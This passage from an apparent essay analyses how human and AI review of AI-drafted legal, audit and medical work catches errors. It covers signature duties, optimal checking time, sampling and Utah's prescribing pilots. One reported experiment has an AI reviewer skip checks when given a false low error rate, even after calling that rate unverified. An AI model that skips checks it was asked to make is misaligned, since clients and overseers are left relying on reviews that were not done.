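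Some courts have concluded that mild penalties do not work. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, quote a federal court's explanation that "lesser sanctions have been insufficient to deter the conduct". Courts are still imposing penalties. In 2026, New Mexico's highest court fined a lawyer in a murder appeal over police testimony that ChatGPT had invented, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. But judges are badly placed to assess deterrence, because they never hear about the lawyers who checked their citations for fear of a fine.

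The count has the same weakness. It can't show that signatures fail, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings there were, how many contained an invented citation before review, or how many invented citations escaped notice. Charlotin's database covers only decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. Two very different situations could produce the same number of cases:

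| | Careful signers | Careless signers |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted filings | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Drafts with an invented citation | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Errors the signer catches | 9,000 | 5,000 |
| Errors that reach the court | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Share that the court notices and records | 50% | 10% |
| Cases in the database | 500 | 500 |

Even a rough denominator is hard to estimate. Williams cites a study in which a detector flagged AI-generated text in about 18% of sampled federal civil complaints in 2026, and Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* reports 633,000 civil cases pending in 2025. If 18% of those cases had begun with an AI-assisted complaint, that would be about 114,000 cases, or roughly 100 for every American case in the database in June. But the figures don't match well, because many pending cases began before AI drafting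 was common, one case can involve dozens of filings, and the database includes state courts. Detectors also make mistakes. Charlotin thinks there are not many cases, "all things considered".

The trend is also hard to interpret. The database contains 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second and 376 from the third. By November 23, with more than five weeks of the fourth quarter left, Charlotin had recorded 117 for that quarter. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson had reported steady growth as recently as June. Charlotin mostly attributes the later decline to improved models and tools, but Liu, Stammbach and Henderson found that GPT-5.1, from late 2025, invented 6.57% of its case citations, compared with 1.23% for the best of the GPT-4o versions they tested. Better checking by lawyers may also have contributed to the decline, but we can't tell from the count how much of it was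 due to checking and how much to better models and tools.

Errors may also be becoming harder to find with a quick check. Calvert's *A Ceaseless Struggle* (2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the problem is now often false quotations or misstatements of law. Bloomberg Law's *AI Slop Filings Show Lawyers Must Do More Than Check Citations* (2026) describes polished filings in which every case is real, but nothing suggests that a lawyer engaged with the record. Such filings would not appear in a count of invented cases.

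### What accountability does in experiments

In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform a simulated flight task with an automated aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong advice. Students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions were less prone to automation bias than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other aspects of the task, such as speed, did not have the same benefit.

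That distinction matters in a professional firm because the experiment suggests that people put their effort into what they expect to have to explain. A junior who signs off an AI draft is accountable in principle for its accuracy, but their manager may ask every week about hours and deadlines and almost never about errors.

Professionals seem to respond less to being told they are accountable. In an earlier experiment, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) found that it made no clear difference to airline pilots. Pilots who felt more accountable checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. But perhaps careful pilots tend to feel more accountable, in which case making pilots feel more accountable would not help. Pilots already feel responsible for the aircraft, so an extra instruction may add little, much as naming American audit partners seems to have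 added little to their existing duties.

The kind of accountability matters too. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed the research and concluded that people think more carefully when they know in advance that they will have to justify their decision process to a well-informed audience whose views they don't know. People who learn this only after deciding tend to defend what they have already done. Requiring a signature at the end of a review can therefore do little to encourage careful checking if the signer does not expect to be asked how they checked the draft.

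There is little good evidence that signing itself makes people more careful or honest. Shu and colleagues (2012) reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed before answering. A larger team that included the original researchers failed to reproduce the result in 2020, and the journal retracted the paper in 2021 over apparently fabricated data.

### When a duty to oversee only moves the blame

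Some critics argue that oversight duties can do harm even when people take them seriously. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. When a complex system fails, the nearest person takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. Public accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes, although the automation had left them with little practice for the situation they faced when it suddenly handed over control.

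Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks that research suggests they can't reliably perform. Such a policy can make a faulty system look acceptable because a person is nominally checking it, and can shift responsibility for errors from the agency and the vendor to that person. Green would require agencies to show evidence that their proposed oversight works before adopting a system.

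How far this applies to a signed AI draft depends on the signer's position. An engagement partner can open the lease, hire a valuer or refuse to sign, unlike a pilot with seconds to react. But a junior with 48 AI-drafted memos to approve in a day has a duty to review them and no real ability to do it, so the junior would take the blame for the firm's decision to set that workload.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act partly answers this criticism, because it requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them for human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though being aware of the bias doesn't mean they will resist it. The EU has postponed the requirement from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk systems and to August 2,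 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The requirement will directly cover few AI-drafted deliverables. For example, a tool that helps lawyers write briefs generally doesn't count as high-risk, although AI that helps judges research and interpret the law does.

Williams makes a related criticism of the legal system. In official documents, New York's legal institutions repeatedly ask for evidence about AI tools, such as error rates by task and lists of unsuitable uses. Because that evidence mostly doesn't exist, they instead require training, written policies, small private trials and human review, which are easy to document and look like diligence. But a certificate of review shows only that someone reviewed the filing, and for most legal tasks nobody has measured how many errors such a review catches.

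One of Williams's examples is *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a federal case from Mississippi decided in June 2026. The law firm had a written policy requiring lawyers to verify AI output independently, but one of its lawyers filed documents with invented material anyway. The court ordered that lawyer to attend training on AI tools. In Williams's view, the policy did not specify how much verification this tool and task required.

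That explanation seems too generous. The lawyer didn't need an error rate to know that a cited case should exist, and could have followed the policy by looking up each one. Williams's argument works better for misread holdings and missing precedents, where a conscientious lawyer doesn't know how much checking is enough. Even without new research, a policy can tell lawyers to open every cited case and find the quoted passage, which leaves much less room for a nominal review than an instruction to verify the output.

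### The case for signatures

The best argument for signatures is that they give the signer a reason to check. That reason is strong when checking saves the signer much more than it costs. Suppose a lawyer needs an hour, worth $300, to check the citations in an AI-drafted brief. One draft in ten contains an invented case, the check finds 90% of these cases, a judge or opponent would notice half of any left in the brief, and being caught costs the lawyer $20,000 in fines and lost business. The check then saves the lawyer an average of 0.10 × 0.90 × 0.50 × $20,000 = $900 per brief, compared with $300 for the hour.

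Suppose one draft in ten omits an important precedent. Checking for the omission takes four hours, worth $1,200, and catches it half the time. If anyone would notice the omission in only 5% of cases, the check saves the lawyer an average of 0.10 × 0.50 × 0.05 × $20,000 = $50. A lawyer who cared only about money would skip the check, even if the omission could lose the client's case. Most lawyers care about more than money, but a signature adds almost nothing to their motivation to check in this case.

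Better models weaken the incentive further. If only one draft in 100 contains an invented case, the citation check saves the lawyer $90 on average, which is less than it costs. Each remaining error still harms clients as much as before. Raising the fine would help, but a lawyer who thinks discovery is very unlikely may ignore even a large one. Making discovery more likely is probably more effective, and audit inspectors do this by examining signed work that nobody has complained about. Firms had to answer for what the inspectors found, which is one reason the fall in audit deficiencies is at least weak evidence in favor of sign-off.

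Signatures also make work traceable. The Australian government knew which firm to ask for a refund. Each filing had a named lawyer behind it, so Pfefferkorn could identify five lawyers who appeared in more than one case, including one who appeared in four within 30 days. Without names, those cases would have looked unrelated, and nobody could have examined the same lawyers' other work.

Finally, liability gives firms a reason to invest in checking before anything goes wrong. A firm that pays for its errors can justify buying a citation checker, hiring reviewers or limiting how many drafts each person approves. A disclaimer that AI may make mistakes has the opposite effect, because it leaves the client to find the errors. This argument works only if liability reaches the people who control the budget and workload. If the firm can discipline a junior and carry on as before, it has little reason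 to spend on better review.

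## How much checking is enough?

A reviewer has checked a draft enough when another minute of checking would cost more than the harm it is likely to prevent. That point depends on how often drafts are wrong, how quickly the reviewer finds errors and how much harm a missed error does. Few firms know these numbers, but a firm can estimate the first two from its own drafts.

### From audit risk to escaped errors

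Auditors usually split the risk of material misstatement into two parts, which gives the full audit risk model:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Inherent risk is the chance that a material misstatement arises. Control risk is the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent or correct it. The auditor can't change either, so they assess both and do enough work to lower detection risk to the level they need.

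A similar formula works for an AI draft:

chance of an escaped error = chance of an error in the draft × chance that automatic checks miss it × chance that the reviewer misses it

Say an AI system drafts 1,000 lease memos for a firm, and 200 of them contain one serious error each. Programs that look up citations and add up rents catch 60% of the errors, leaving 80. If reviewers miss half of those, 40 memos, or 4% of the total, will still contain a serious error (0.20 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.04).

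The true number is probably higher, because the factors are not independent. Programs and reviewers tend to catch the same kinds of error. In the table below, reviewers miss 30% of wrong statements and 80% of omissions, or half of the original 200 errors overall.

| | Errors in the drafts | Left after automatic checks | Missed by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 120 | 6 | About 2 |
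| Omissions | 80 | 74 | About 59 |
| Total | 200 | 80 | About 61 |

As with an improved tool, the remaining errors are mostly ones that reviewers are bad at finding, so reviewers now miss 76% of them. The last factor in the formula must therefore be the chance that a reviewer misses an error that the automatic checks already missed. A firm can measure this chance only on drafts that have been through those checks.

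Reviewers' behavior also links the factors. A reviewer who knows that a program has checked the citations may stop opening the cases. The link sometimes helps, as when a program flags a blank entry and the reviewer reads the rest of that memo more closely.

### The best amount of checking

The formula doesn't tell a reviewer how long to spend on a draft. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model that does. It treats checking as a search and measures everything in minutes:

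- q is the chance that the draft contains an error that matters.
- V is the time the reviewer spends checking.
- κ (the Greek letter kappa) is the average time it takes to find an error that is there.
- R is the time it takes to repair an error once the reviewer has found it.
- c is the cost of an escaped error to whoever has to deal with it later.
- P and L are the time spent writing the instructions and waiting for the draft.

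If the draft contains an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). This comes from search theory, which US Navy analysts worked on in the 1940s. With κ = 5, the reviewer has a 63% chance of finding the error in five minutes, 86% in ten and 95% in fifteen. The average total cost of a draft is then:

P + L + V + q(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + q e^(−V/κ) c

Each extra minute of checking finds less than the one before. The reviewer should stop when the next minute would save, on average, only a minute of later trouble. Solving for that point gives the best checking time:

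V = κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

The threshold q† is the error rate below which checking doesn't pay at all. In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, a repair takes 10 minutes and an escaped error costs 600 minutes, or ten hours. The threshold is 5/590, about 0.85%. The formulas give these results for models of different quality:

| Drafts with an error (q) | Best checking time | Share of errors found | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts |
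|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 10% | 12.3 minutes | 92% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | None | None | 5 |

As the last column shows, the number of escaped errors stays the same while the error rate falls from 20% to 1%, because the reviewer always stops when 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. A better model therefore makes the work faster, but fewer errors escape only once the model is good enough that nobody should check its drafts.

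In the meantime, a firm that wants fewer escaped errors has to make errors quicker to find, for example by adding links to the sources. Halving κ roughly halves the number that escape. Higher stakes also justify more checking, though not in proportion. If an escaped error means 100 lost hours instead of ten, the reviewer should spend about 12 more minutes on each draft, and about a tenth as many errors will escape.

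The threshold depends on whose losses c includes. If an error sets the client back 600 minutes but the signer only 60, the signer's own threshold is 5/50, or 10%. A signer who considers only their own losses will send out drafts with an 8% error rate without reading them. This is another form of the incentive problem with signatures, and a good reason for the firm, rather than each signer, to set the amount of checking.

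Checking time also limits how much time AI can save. In GDPval, OpenAI's test of models on professional tasks, experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task themselves and 109 to review a draft. As Lijo points out, an expert who reviews every draft can therefore be at most 3.7 times faster, even if the drafts arrive instantly. OpenAI's announcement described the models themselves as roughly 100 times faster than experts.

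### The cost of trusting a model too much

A reviewer who overestimates a model's accuracy will check too little. If the model makes an error in 20% of drafts but the reviewer believes the figure is 2%, the reviewer spends 4.3 minutes on each draft instead of 15.8 and misses 85 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 8.5.

If the reviewer believes the error rate is m times lower than it is, and still checks a little, the average loss per draft is κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes. With m = 10 and κ = 5, the reviewer spends about 12 fewer minutes checking each draft, but the extra missed errors lead to a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Overestimating the error rate by a factor of ten loses only about 7 minutes. A firm that is unsure how good its model is should therefore assume the higher error rate.

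The Boston Consulting Group experiment shows a similar pattern in people. On a problem chosen to be too hard for GPT-4, consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average. Those who had GPT-4 and some training in prompting took 26.2 minutes, but their error rate was 24.5 percentage points higher. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the increase in the error rate and finds that using AI was worthwhile only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to put right. Most clients would lose far more than that from bad advice. The consultants may have trusted the model too much, or they may have had little to lose in an experiment.

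Lijo tested the model of checking on AI reviewers, which some firms already use. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed one-page briefs with nine figures from companies' quarterly filings. Some briefs had one planted wrong figure. The reviewer could look up the true figures one at a time, and it was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as ten hours lost. Checking all nine figures took 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of the briefs had an error.

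When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, as predicted. But the increase was not gradual, because in 96% of reviews the reviewer looked up either none or all of the nine figures. At an error rate of 2%, the reviewer checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. From 10% upward, the reviewer checked every figure in every review and missed no errors.

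In another part of the test, 30% of the briefs were wrong but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer then checked nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of all the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Based on the times given in the instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. A warning to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, the reviewer described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing.

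This is decent evidence that a false track record can ruin an AI reviewer's work. It is weaker evidence about people, who seldom have the costs written out for them. The test also used only one reviewing model, and any error could be found by looking up nine figures, so it did not cover omissions.

### Where the assumptions fail

The exact results depend on five assumptions, all of which are simpler than real review.

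| Assumption | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A draft contains at most one error that matters | A misread lease can make several figures wrong |
| Steady searching will eventually find any error | The reviewer may lack the document or the expertise needed to see it |
| Repairs are always sound | A correction can introduce a new error |
| The reviewer minimizes the total cost, including the cost to others, given the error rate they believe | Signers may bear only part of the cost |
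| The reviewer decides on a checking time in advance and uses all of it | Many people stop at the first serious error they find |

The second assumption is the most doubtful for professional work. A manager who has never seen the largest tenant's letter won't find the omission by reading the valuation memo for another hour. For such errors κ is practically infinite, and the manager's time is better spent going through the correspondence or asking a colleague. The model is most useful for errors that the reviewer could find by reading the draft.

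Other failures do less damage. If reviewers stop at the first error they find, the escape rate stays near 0.85% for good models and falls to 0.60% when 30% of drafts are wrong, so slightly more errors get through with a better model. The warning about over-trust is more robust. Lijo proves that, even without the second assumption, a reviewer who underestimates the error rate never checks for longer and never lets fewer errors through than one who knows it.

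A firm can replace the invented numbers with its own. If its reviewers find half the errors in ten minutes, which is about the detection rate it should expect on open-ended drafts, then κ is 10/ln 2, or 14.4 minutes. With the same costs and a model that errs 20% of the time, they should spend about 30 minutes on each draft. The cost of an escaped error is harder to measure and requires judgment.

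### Earning the right to check less

A firm may check less only if it knows that errors are rare, and it learns this by thoroughly checking a random sample of drafts. If the error rate is q, the chance that k randomly chosen drafts are all clean is (1 − q)^k. At an error rate of 5%, 59 drafts would all be clean only 4.8% of the time. If a firm checks 59 drafts and finds no errors, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. Auditors use the same arithmetic to decide how many items to examine in a test of controls.

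| Error rate to rule out | Clean drafts needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.85% (Lijo's threshold) | 352 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Ruling out an error rate of q or higher takes about 3/q drafts if none contains an error, so ruling out a rate ten times lower takes about ten times as many drafts. A firm that finds one error can still support a rate below 5%, but it needs a sample of 93 drafts rather than 59.

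The arithmetic assumes that whoever checks the sample finds every error. If they find only half, 59 apparently clean drafts support the claim that the error rate is below about 10%, not 5%. The sample therefore needs a much more thorough check than ordinary review, preferably including re-performance. The drafts must also come from the kind of work and the version of the system that the firm plans to rely on.

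A small practice that writes 40 opinions a year would need almost nine years to collect 352, and its vendor would have replaced the model several times by then. Such a practice has to test the model on old files, pool results with other firms or keep checking every draft.

In Lijo's experiment, the drafting model, Claude Haiku 5.5, made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which supports an error rate below 2.1%. At the stated costs, checking was worthwhile only if the rate was above 4.5%, so the review could have stopped. But many of the briefs were near-copies covering the same companies' filings, so together they provide less evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would.

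### Utah's prescribing pilot

Utah has put numbers on when a professional may stop approving each AI decision. On October 5, 2026, a pilot began in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health writes first prescriptions for acne creams and gels. As Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, physicians review its work in three stages. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's description:

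1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. For up to 500 patients, the system prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterward.
3. After that, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has referred to a person.

Moving to the next stage requires at least 95% agreement with the physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Reports differ on some details. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) mentions only one physician in the first stage and describes the later reviews as daily and then weekly.

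If the first 100 prescriptions contained no errors, a result the company has not reported, the true error rate could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence. If the next stage also went perfectly, 500 clean cases would still allow a rate of about 0.6%, or six wrong prescriptions in every 1,000. That may be acceptable for a mild skin cream, but it would not be for a blood thinner.

The actual rule on agreement allows five disagreements in 100 cases, a result compatible with a long-run disagreement rate of about 10%. But disagreement doesn't always mean the AI was wrong, since two doctors may reasonably choose different creams. The monthly sample can also easily miss a rare problem. If 1% of prescriptions were wrong and the physician reviewed 100 in a month, there would be a 37% chance that the sample included no wrong prescriptions.

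Results from another Utah pilot, in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions, suggest that perfect runs are unlikely. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals the system recommended in its first five months. In the remaining cases they asked for more information, and a second physician reviewed the renewal. At least one physician accepted the renewal in 97% of all cases. The system's failure rate was therefore 9% or 3%, depending on how many doctors a firm asks and how it settles their disagreements. The company's own physicians did the reviewing, and the sample was small.

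Utah sets a higher bar when the stakes are higher. For a third company, Legion, which renews psychiatric medications, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy requires more than 98% agreement on the first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Even if Legion barely passed the second stage, with nine disagreements, its long-run disagreement rate would be unlikely to exceed about 1.6%.

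The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for physical or medical harm that its AI's output causes. This gives the company a reason to keep checking after the rules allow it to check less.

### Reviewers miss more when errors are rare

Experiments on visual search suggest that errors are harder to find when they are rare, but Lijo's model assumes that an error is equally easy to find whether one draft in five contains one or one in 500. Wolfe and colleagues (2005) asked people to look for targets in images. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

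Later studies have found the same effect with mammograms, skin lesions and road hazards. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that it affects trained radiologists and airport screeners, not just laboratory volunteers. These professionals look for very rare targets. For example, screening programs in North America find three or four cancers per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

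Inattention seems to be a large part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of images, and attributed most of the misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If so, telling reviewers to spend longer on each draft may not help much. The misses are also hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback led people to find more of the rare ones. Those bursts also raised more false alarms.

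A reviewer who has read 200 sound drafts in a row is plausibly in much the same position as a baggage screener. But reading a memo is different from scanning an image, and nobody has shown that the numbers for scanning also apply to reading.

Better models would still be worth having, because fewer errors would escape review. At Wolfe's rates, people checking 1,000 images would miss 35 targets when 500 are present and 3 when only 10 are. If their miss rate had stayed the same, they would have missed 0.7 of the 10 on average. A firm that improves its model and assumes its reviewers still catch the same share of errors will therefore underestimate how many escape.

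A better model could even lead to more escaped errors. Say the error rate falls from 20% to 2%, and reviewers become less attentive as a result, doubling κ from 5 to 10 minutes. In Lijo's model the threshold rises to 1.7%, so the best checking time drops to under two minutes and twice as many errors escape as before. The numbers are invented, but they show that the benefits of a better model depend partly on reviewers' attention.

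The effect also weakens the case for checking less after a long clean run. A firm could record 352 clean drafts because its model is excellent or because its reviewers have stopped noticing errors. To tell which, it needs to measure how often its reviewers catch errors, for example by planting some in the drafts.

### Can a firm sample documents that are all different?

Acne prescriptions are much alike, especially since Nolla's system can only choose from preapproved treatments, but legal opinions and consulting reports vary far more. Williams doubts that statistical methods apply to a generated brief, and adds that a judgment about one such document does not generalize to others. On this view, a reviewer who finds no errors in 59 memos has learned nothing about whether the sixtieth is sound.

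A firm that checks a sample of AI drafts is testing a particular system on a particular kind of task. The drafts differ from one another, but so do the invoices in an audit sample, and factories and auditors routinely rely on sampling. The results apply to future drafts if those drafts are similar enough to the sampled ones to contain errors about as often. The American Bar Association evidently thinks they can be, since its ethics opinion lets lawyers check less when earlier testing supports it.

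Firms usually pay too little attention to how much the drafts differ from one another. A firm might check 300 lease memos, find no errors and conclude that the error rate is below 1%. If 285 of them covered standard office leases and 15 covered unusual ones, such as leases of land under a wind farm, that conclusion holds only for the standard leases. The 15 clean memos on unusual leases are compatible with an error rate of up to 18% for such leases. The firm should therefore count each kind of work separately and check every draft of the kinds it seldom sees.

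Sampling can also work inside a single document. A due diligence report for a merger may be unlike any other, but it might contain 1,000 statements that cite a source. If a lawyer checks 59 of them at random and all are right, fewer than 5% of the 1,000 are probably wrong. This result helps the lawyer decide whether to review the draft or send it back for another attempt. It isn't enough to justify signing the report, because nearly 50 statements could still be wrong, and one might concern a debt that would stop the deal. The lawyer still has to check every statement on which the client's decision depends, and look separately for anything the report should have included but left out.

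## Which ways of organizing review catch more errors?

Review catches more errors when the reviewer can check each claim against its source in seconds, and when they answer the important questions themselves before seeing the draft's answers. A second reviewer helps too, especially one who doesn't know what the first concluded. AI reviewers find many wrong statements for a few cents each but are poor at noticing what a draft leaves out.

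Most of the evidence comes from medical diagnosis and from laboratory tasks with one right answer. No trial seems to have compared these methods on AI-drafted audit memos or legal opinions, so the ratings below involve some judgment.

| Method | Why it might work | Evidence that it raises detection | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent view first | The reviewer can't lean on an answer they haven't seen | Mixed | The reviewer does part of the work again |
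| Links from claims to sources | Checking a claim takes seconds | Fairly good for wrong statements | Building or buying the tool |
| Second human reviewer | Different people miss different errors | Fairly good if they judge separately | Up to twice the review time |
| Re-performing a sample | Someone repeats the work from the sources | Catches few errors directly, but measures how many escape | The full cost of the repeated work |
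| Planted errors | Reviewers learn what they miss | Some from image searches, little from documents | Preparing the errors and removing them afterward |
| AI reviewer | It can read every draft in full | Good for wrong statements, weak for omissions | Time spent on false alarms |

### Deciding before reading the draft

People who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. In the valuation example, the valuer chose a yield before opening the memo, so the memo's figure couldn't influence the choice. The FRC suggests forming an independent view like this but doesn't require it.

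Some software enforces the same order by hiding the AI's recommendation until the user has committed to an answer. This is one of several "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt people so that they think before accepting a suggestion. According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, forcing functions reduce automation bias in one-off decisions more reliably than explanations do. But in an experiment where 373 participants judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, three forcing functions failed to reduce the bias, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

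Forcing functions are also unpopular. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the ones that best reduced over-reliance in earlier research often struck users as frustrating or cumbersome. *Who Does What?*, a paper on the roles people give language models, cites work suggesting that forcing functions can make automation bias worse, and mentions doctors who tire of alerts.

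The most direct test in medicine found no overall benefit from having doctors answer first. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 American doctors to see an AI's analysis of difficult cases before or after giving their own. The AI-first group scored 85% and the AI-second group 82%, a difference that could easily be chance, but the AI-first group did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI-second doctors had scored 75% before they saw the AI's analysis.

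This result is weaker evidence against the method than it seems. The AI alone scored higher than the unaided doctors, so deferring to it was usually a good idea. The researchers also planted no errors, and an independent view is most useful when the draft is wrong. The method added only about one minute on a ten-minute case.

The trial's transcripts suggested that the doctor's answer also influenced the AI, even though the researchers had told it to analyze each case before considering that answer. A firm that wants two independent views should therefore have the system finish its draft before anyone enters the reviewer's opinion.

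A reviewer can form an independent view of the points on which a memo's conclusion depends, though doing so for every sentence of a 40-page memo would mean writing another memo. Before opening the valuation memo, the manager could spend ten minutes writing down a rough yield, the total rent and everything that might lower the building's value. The manager then has a chance of noticing if the memo omits a risk on the list, such as tenants leaving.

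### Source links, explanations and training

Links to sources make claims easier to check. In the default-judgment experiment, law students who could open the cited passage in each filing were faster and more accurate. *AI Watchdog* describes five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A link to clause 14 meets that condition, but a three-paragraph explanation of why the suburban office market justifies a 6.5% yield probably doesn't.

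*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) also reports that AI suggestions helped when they narrowed a long text down to one specific thing for people to look for. When the AI offered two possible answers and the second was right, people may have anchored on the first, so perhaps a tool that shows alternatives should not rank them.

The evidence on explanations is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. But Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists who saw a language model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2% more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2% more accurate than those who saw only its answer. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports that showing a list of possible diagnoses instead, which is how doctors often present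 their thinking, increased the risk of following wrong suggestions.

These findings are consistent if explanations help only when readers can check them. A radiologist can find errors by comparing each step with the image, even if the steps don't accurately describe how the model reached its answer. A reader who can't check the steps learns only that the model gave reasons for its answer.

Training also has a mixed record. Planted errors misled physicians even after twenty hours of AI training. In the Boston Consulting Group experiment, 70% of consultants who received only GPT-4 solved the problem designed to mislead it, compared with 60% of those who were also trained to prompt it. Perhaps the training made them more confident in the tool.

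Training people on a tool's failures looks more promising. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, let some people experience an aid's mistakes while they learned to run a simulated industrial process. Those people later checked its advice more thoroughly, though the training didn't remove the problem entirely. Showing new reviewers a dozen bad drafts that earlier reviewers passed would take little effort, but an experiment with only 24 participants is weak support for it.

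### A second human reviewer

Audit firms have long reviewed work in layers, and researchers have tested those layers by planting errors in workpapers. Ramsay's *Senior/Manager Differences in Audit Workpaper Review Performance* (1994) found that managers were relatively better at spotting conceptual errors, such as a test that doesn't address the risk. Seniors, who rank below managers, were relatively better at spotting mechanical errors, such as a wrong total. Owhoso, Messier and Lynch (2002) found that reviewers detected more errors when working in the industry they specialized in.

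A second reviewer adds most when they know different things from the first. Two people of the same rank and background tend to miss the same errors. Programs can now catch many of the mechanical errors in an AI draft, so the manager's review is harder to replace than the review for mechanical errors.

Firms also can't rely on partners' impressions of who reviews well. Messier, Owhoso and Rakovski (2008) asked audit partners to predict how well their subordinates would detect errors, and the partners tended to be overconfident.

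A different arrangement brings in the second person only when the first disagrees with the AI. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, call it the hybrid confirmation tree:

1. A person and an AI system each answer the question without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that answer stands.
3. If they disagree, a second person breaks the tie.

The researchers simulated this method using more than 41,000 decisions that people had already made, drawn from ten datasets on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and detecting fake videos. They compared it with the usual arrangement, in which a person sees the AI's advice and then decides. The method was more accurate on all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases.

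However, the tree was better overall because it used more of the AI's correct answers, but it also let through more of the wrong ones. When the AI was right, the tree was about 10 percentage points more accurate than people with AI advice. When the AI was wrong, it was about 12 points less accurate. The gains outweighed the losses because the AI was right 77% of the time. If both effects stayed the same size, the tree would lose its advantage with an AI that was right less than about 53% of the time.

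| When the AI and the first person disagreed | Person with AI advice | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|
| AI right: final answer followed the AI | 34% | 71% |
| AI wrong: final answer rejected the AI | 80% | 47% |

Whether a firm should use the tree therefore depends on which mistake it fears more. The tree suits a question with a short answer, such as whether a contract contains a lease, when rejecting a good answer and accepting a bad one both do harm. It suits a signed opinion less well, because nobody checks further when the AI and the first reviewer agree on a wrong answer. The method also needs people who can do the task. When the task was spotting fake hotel reviews, which people alone got right 51% of the time, the method did worse than AI advice with some kinds of explanation.

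Two people who review a draft separately can also estimate how many errors both have missed. Suppose one finds 12 errors in a long report, the other finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 6 of the first's 12, or half, so a reasonable guess is that their 10 errors are half of the total:

estimated total = 12 × 10 / 6 = 20

Together the two reviewers found 16 different errors, so about 4 remain. Biologists estimate fish populations the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. The estimate assumes that all errors are equally easy to find and that the reviewers work independently. In practice both reviewers tend to find the easy errors, so the true number left is usually higher than the estimate.

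The two reviewers should discuss their lists afterward. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals alone, then discuss their disagreements in pairs and revise their scores. Agreement with researchers from a different pair rose from 53% to 68%, although the 68% figure counts only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. Some disagreements existed only because one person had misread the proposal, a mistake that a short discussion can fix.

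### Rescreened smears and imaginary bombs

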